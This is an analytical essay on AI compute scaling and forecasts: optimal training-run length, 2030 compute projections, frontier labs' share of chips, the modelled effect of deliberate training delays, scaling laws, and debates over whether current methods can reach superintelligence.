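There is a point beyond which longer runs stop paying. Suppose a company must release a model on a fixed date. A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and worse algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves

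useful training ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. So g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On the trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit gets shorter when progress gets faster: if algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be less than six months. (The formula assumes that the developer cannot change chips or methods partway through, which is not quite true, since engineers can add new chips to a run.)

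Developers may have stopped lengthening training runs well short of the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, cites signs that the largest runs had settled at around two months. If so, further growth in training compute has to come almost entirely from using more chips at once.

### The 2030 forecasts

According to the 2024 analysis, training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often failed to write a coherent page.

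The forecast's power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of capacity. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would have to rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

*AI in 2030* lowered the compute estimate by half, to about 10²⁹ FLOP, but raised the power estimate to about 10 gigawatts. A shorter training run could explain the increase in power. The earlier estimate assumed a run three times as long as Llama's, or about 216 days. Doing half the compute in 60 days would require about 11 gigawatts.

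Both forecasts extend a trend that has lasted since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over that period. The trend held after GPT-4. Grok 4, released 28 months later, used about 24 times as much compute, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP between late 2028 and spring 2029, and 2 × 10²⁹ later in 2029.

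Grok 4 dates from July 2025, which weakens this argument. To stay on even the fourfold trend, someone would need to have trained a model with about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now. Colossus 2 could do that in about three months, so the hardware exists, but no such run is publicly known.

Finishing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29 million H100-equivalents, assuming 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. That is eight times what Meta plans for Hyperion. A nine-month run would take about 11 million. Either is possible by 2030 if the computing capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven to ten months, or if a developer combines several sites.

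Other limits are further away. Each training step must finish before the next can begin, and signals take time to travel through the network and between chips. The 2024 analysis estimated that these delays would cap training between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It also projected that there would be enough training data if images, video and other sources could supplement text.

### What happens when the labs have taken their share?

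OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, considers how long they can keep doing so. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, its compute grew roughly fourfold each year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

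You starts with the two companies holding 20% of the world's AI compute, close to their real share. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year:

| Years from the start | Labs' compute | World's compute | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 times | 3 times | 27% |
| 2 | 16 times | 9 times | 36% |
| 3 | 64 times | 27 times | 47% |
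| 4 | 256 times | 81 times | 63% |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 243 times | 84% |

The two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also want chips, so the two have less room to grow than the table suggests. If the world's stock of AI chips grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent additions, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

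Some of this shift has already happened through rentals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute immediately, without requiring any new chips.

Once the labs have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. They could then keep growing fourfold a year only if the computing capacity added each year also grew fourfold. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending must grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). In 2025, large cloud companies' spending rose 70% while new capacity rose 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. At that rate, spending would need to grow 2.5-fold a year. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027, two years of growth at these rates would bring it to between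 $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029, or about 5–8% of the world economy today. This would be feasible, You concludes, only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

Slower growth would still leave the labs with far more compute each year. The stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates it would reach roughly 53 million by the end of 2026. Suppose spending then stopped rising, a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, and few chips wore out. The stock would still reach about 225 million by the end of 2029, more than four times the 2026 figure. Growth would average about 60% a year, a sharp drop from tripling, and the rate would keep falling.

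The largest training runs could also grow faster than total supply for a while. *AI in 2030* put a single frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity, and a lab can move chips from experiments and customers to its biggest model. But that leaves fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms and for the customers who help pay for them.

### Slowing down on purpose

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the company will use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few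 months ahead of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to change little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the run waits, and they can apply what they learn to it. More data centres also open in the meantime. At a seven-month doubling time, the largest site grows about 15% in six weeks.

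Making developers wait before they use a new model for AI research has more effect, because it slows every round of improvement. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

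*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and also finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

All of these numbers come from one model, in which AI speeds up AI research a great deal. If that feedback is weaker than the AI Futures Project believes, keeping a new AI model out of research would cause less delay, and postponing a large training run could matter more. The group wants a much longer slowdown. It favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. It also prefers limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research to rules that block a model only when its safety falls behind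 its abilities.

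## What does each further increase in compute buy?

The belief that more compute reliably produces better models rests on experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained transformers with between 768 weights and 1.5 billion, and tested how well each one predicted the next token of a text. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

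The loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. Doubling the number of weights cut it by about 5%, and a tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude, although it would have to flatten eventually. A company could now estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded from training more than 400 models that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's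 earlier model Gopher but trained on more than four times as much data, for about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and cost less to run.

They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its limited training data. Together, these penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The researchers estimated the constants E, A, B, α and β from their training runs.

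For a given training budget, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often go far beyond that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### How much compute halves the reducible loss?

Training compute is about 6ND. If a developer always splits it in the best way between size and data, the two penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to

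C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. That multiple is sensitive to the exponents, and researchers have estimated different exponents from the same experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. Its error ranges were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit, based on 217 of the smaller runs.

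| Fit | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.199 | 33 times |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, halving the reducible loss takes between two and a half and three and a quarter years.

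Chinchilla shows what such a halving means. It had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the 2024 refit gives a loss of

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

With about 50 times Chinchilla's compute, or about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could make both the model and its dataset seven times as large. This is a little more compute than GPT-4's training used, and the loss would fall to 1.895. Chinchilla gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 13.9%. The larger model would give it 15.0%, and no model could do better than 16.2%.

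Each halving also costs far more than the last. Renting enough chips for 50 times Grok 4's training compute would cost $26 billion to $53 billion, and the next halving would cost more than a trillion. Cheaper chips and better algorithms will lower these costs. The formula may not hold at this scale, since the models used to fit it had at most about 16 billion weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

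### Why a small improvement can matter a lot

Using 50 times the compute raises the figure only from 13.9% to 15.0%. Because the loss is an average over every token, including many that hardly matter, this small change could hide a large change on the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program is correct.

Small improvements can also add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, every step is equally hard, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing t steps is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find H, the longest task that the model completes with success rate s:

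H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A benchmark of short questions would not show most of that gain.

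Sinha and colleagues also tested models on long tasks. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. This required no knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model, which had 32 billion weights, fell below 50% success within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do each step.

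Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. When the researchers planted errors in a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more new errors, and larger models were no better at resisting this. Reasoning before each answer fixed the problem and also let models complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

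Under this formula, when errors are rare, halving the error rate only doubles the length of task a model can complete. If errors on each step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, one doubling would require 50 times as much pretraining compute, which would take nearly three years to reach at recent rates of compute growth. Extra accuracy hardly helps with a task that contains a step the model cannot do at all.

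### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, or to let a finished model reason for longer. In November 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that extra compute improves performance much less when used for reinforcement learning than when used for reasoning. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. When o1 used 100 times as much compute for reasoning, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to go from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and its successor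 o3 was similar, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching the improvement from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much compute for reasoning, which implies about a million times as much for reinforcement learning. One reason is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score after a very long attempt. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that the model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

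Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because developers had used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds only 10%. But xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before this became impractical. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use of the model.

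Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that long reasoning is expensive, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

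Epoch AI also considers Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning thin, since it comes from a few points on one company's charts. Better algorithms can change the slope, and in one study of smaller models, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the company's costs. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 10,000, but even a doubled slope would leave reinforcement learning only about level with longer reasoning, and each further tenfold increase in compute would still have to be paid for.

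OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more than GPT-5.5 without extra thinking time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out any reasoning. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. This later result counts against Ord's most pessimistic suggestion, that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence because longer reasoning only gives a model more time. However, the test does not separate the effect of more compute from that of better data and algorithms.

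### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer get the same performance from fewer chips. Effective compute counts that saving as if it were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates:

1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11

A threefold algorithmic gain means a developer needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance a year later. Genewein and colleagues round the total down to tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years.

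Each factor is uncertain. The first two multiply to 3.75, close to the growth in the largest training runs, but the computing power of all new chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Replacing 3.75 with 2.5 would lower the total to 7.5. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, would raise the original total to more than 22.

If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, the reducible loss would halve every 19 to 22 months under the 2022 and 2024 fits, instead of every 34 to 39 months with growth in physical compute alone. These fits don't predict how fast useful ability would grow. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially over time, or by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, and so linearly.

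### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Multiplying the rates together assumes, perhaps wrongly, that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

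The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extended the trend to a typical notable model of 2023 and got 352-fold. They multiplied this by 3.7 for the switch from Kaplan's training recipe to Chinchilla's, and by 2.6 for everything else, for a total of about 3,360. The switches to transformers and to Chinchilla's recipe, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically.

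If this is right, a developer with little compute got much less from the same discoveries, and any single rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without improving their design. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

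The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM trend would change them a lot. The experiments also left out better training data, reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found their effect negligible. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they found to one architecture.

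*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding and illustrates it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help without more compute. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. A shortage of chips would then slow algorithmic progress less than the history suggests.

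### What the capability indexes show

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record, with 162.5 in June 2026. On this trend, the best score would be about 169 in early December, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

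No model released in the following two months beat Fable 5 on the ECI, though a gap of that length is within normal variation. Newer models have since passed it on a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 and Fable 5 scored 50.

Training compute did not start growing faster when the ECI did, so the ECI's acceleration more likely came from changes in how developers used their compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, scored 140 less than a month later. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had added 7 points, about as much as a year of progress without them. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but it scored 147, about the same as o3, released three months earlier, and 3 points below GPT-5, released a month later.

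The date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The size of a point is arbitrary, so 14 points a year could mean steady or accelerating growth in usefulness. Epoch AI, which developed the scoring method with funding and researchers from Google DeepMind, calls it an early attempt at combining benchmarks.

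### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the agent usually finishes them much faster.

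METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of its updated 2026 data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's findings for February and March 2026. The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours.

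These numbers do not fit a model that makes random errors at a constant rate. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32), but in METR's data it is only an eighth. Differences between tasks would explain this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Reducing the rate of random errors would help little with the tasks it always fails.

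The horizon has also grown much faster than it would if more pretraining compute were only reducing errors. That alone would double the horizon once in nearly three years, while at the recent rate it would double about ten times in the same period. Either reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better algorithms and data account for much of the difference, or errors on real tasks fall much faster than the loss.

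METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks in January, but the latest models could already do most of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the newsletter Understanding AI reported a time horizon range of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as not genuine.

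The tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's testers have about as much background knowledge as a new employee, and someone who knows the project would often finish sooner. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do considerably worse when people judge the overall quality of the result. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons.

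### The four-month lag

We can also estimate what compute buys by comparing developers that have different amounts of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly come from companies with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), these models trailed the best closed models on the ECI by about four months in the first part of 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag was similar in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157, about four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level.

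Four months is a short lead for so much extra hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151, 4 points higher than Grok 4 had scored nine months earlier. If Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, its pretraining used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total training compute, though reinforcement learning would add to that.

Better algorithms can explain only a small part of this 99% reduction. At an improvement rate of three- to sixfold a year, four months of progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 30–45%, and nine months by 56–74%.

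Much of the rest may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Learning to imitate that reasoning can take far less compute than discovering the same methods through reinforcement learning. A company that distills another company's model benefits from that company's compute as well as its own. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the real gap may be wider than four months.

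What the short lag implies therefore depends on how the followers caught up. If they found most of their improvements themselves, a developer does not need a great deal of compute. If they mainly copied, somebody still has to pay for the large training runs that produce the first model at each level, and has only a few months to earn the money back before a cheaper model catches up.

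## Do current methods lack something that superintelligence needs?

More compute has produced steady gains so far, but nearly all measurements of those gains come from one family of methods. Some prominent researchers think no amount of spending on these methods will produce superintelligence. Others regard the missing abilities as engineering problems that the labs are already solving. The two sides often mean different things by "current methods", so they disagree less than they seem to.

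### What counts as the current paradigm?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the news agency AFP early that year that scaling up large language models (LLMs) would not by itself lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Taken literally, this describes a plan that no frontier lab still follows, since labs now add reinforcement learning, long reasoning, and tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Genewein and colleagues count all of this as part of the current paradigm and say that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

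They also report fairly broad agreement that even this combination is not enough for AGI. Researchers are trying to add longer memory, learning after deployment, and sounder decisions in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues call these additions "evolutions" of the paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or way of training.

The broader definition is more useful for judging the investment because it covers anything a lab can add while keeping a large pretrained network at the centre. Even a paradigm shift might not make the data centres useless, since most of the rival designs are also neural networks and could run on the same chips. The hardware would lose its value only if the new methods needed something very different, such as analog chips.

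There is also a theoretical argument that current methods could produce superintelligence. To predict widely varied data well, a model has to capture the processes that produce the data. If a planner uses those predictions to choose the actions with the best expected results, the combination resembles AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a universally intelligent agent. Larger pretrained models come closer to the ideal predictor, and the software around an agent supplies some of the planning. But no computer can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. It gives some reason to doubt that learning by prediction is inherently unable to produce superintelligence, but it does not show how much compute would be enough.

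### What AI researchers expected in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of those surveyed were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

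The wording covers every current approach, not just language models, but it concerns only scaling. A respondent who expected AGI after one or two new ideas could also have answered "unlikely". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds a similar view. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

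Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical agents, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

According to The Decoder, AAAI's expert panel identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, when reasoning models were only months old.

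### What the methods achieved in mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

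AI had begun solving problems without known answers by then. In August an internal version of Astra solved ten significant open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One proof showed that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on any of them.

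On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

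On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

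These results show that current methods do more than repeat what people have written, but they fill only some of the gaps that critics describe.

### Learning after deployment

A human employee can keep getting better at a job for years, but developers freeze a model's weights when training ends. After that, the model can use what a customer tells it only while that text remains in its context. Training it further on each day's work is risky because adjusting the weights for a new task can damage what the model learned about old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

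Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models have a basic fault. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen when it acts, notice when it is wrong, and adjust. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. People often cite it in favour of scaling language models, but Sutton counts internet text as human knowledge and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start from text. He has proposed a design called OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), in which every part of the agent keeps learning while it runs.

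The labs have so far dealt with the problem mostly by improving the software around the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a good test of this. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. Human testers could solve all of the games.

In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI kept its models' earlier reasoning available from one move to the next and condensed the record when it became too long. The table shows the share of full marks with and without these changes. The scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people.

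| Model | Games | Standard software | With reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | semi-private set | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private set | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

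The weights stayed frozen throughout, so a written record can substitute for much of the learning within one game. It is less clear that notes could replace months of experience in a job, because they take more compute to process as they grow longer, and some skills are hard to write down. Labs can also learn slowly from deployment by training each new model on what they learned from the last one, but this does not give each customer a system that learns that customer's business.

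### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. That would explain why they do well on tests and then make elementary mistakes in use. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a second student who practises for 100 hours and also does well is likely to have the better career.

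Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a return to research, "just with big computers". He wants to build a system that can learn any job as efficiently as a person, but declined to explain how.

Driving is a popular example of the gap. Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the real miles alone would take about 6.7 million hours, about 130,000 times what Florida requires.

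The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the learner also has some 17 years of seeing and moving, and a brain that evolution has prepared for both. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. Pretraining could then serve the same purpose as evolution and childhood, and a fair comparison would consider how much new experience a pretrained model needs.

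ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure this, and the results changed within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both models scored below 0.5% in May 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn efficiently from new experience, but it covers only one kind of experience. The games are closed and always respond to an action in the same way. ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Counting actions also leaves out the thinking between them, and Astra's 99.9% run cost $19,000.

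### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main argument is that a system learns too little from text about how the world works. People rarely write down what everyone knows, such as what happens to a cup when somebody pulls away the tablecloth. Video contains more of this information, but a model that has to predict every pixel uses capacity on irrelevant details that nobody could predict.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses its input into a more abstract description and then predicts how that description will change. An agent can use these predictions to try out actions in simulation before it takes one. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to extend the idea to cause and effect in general, including planning in offices.

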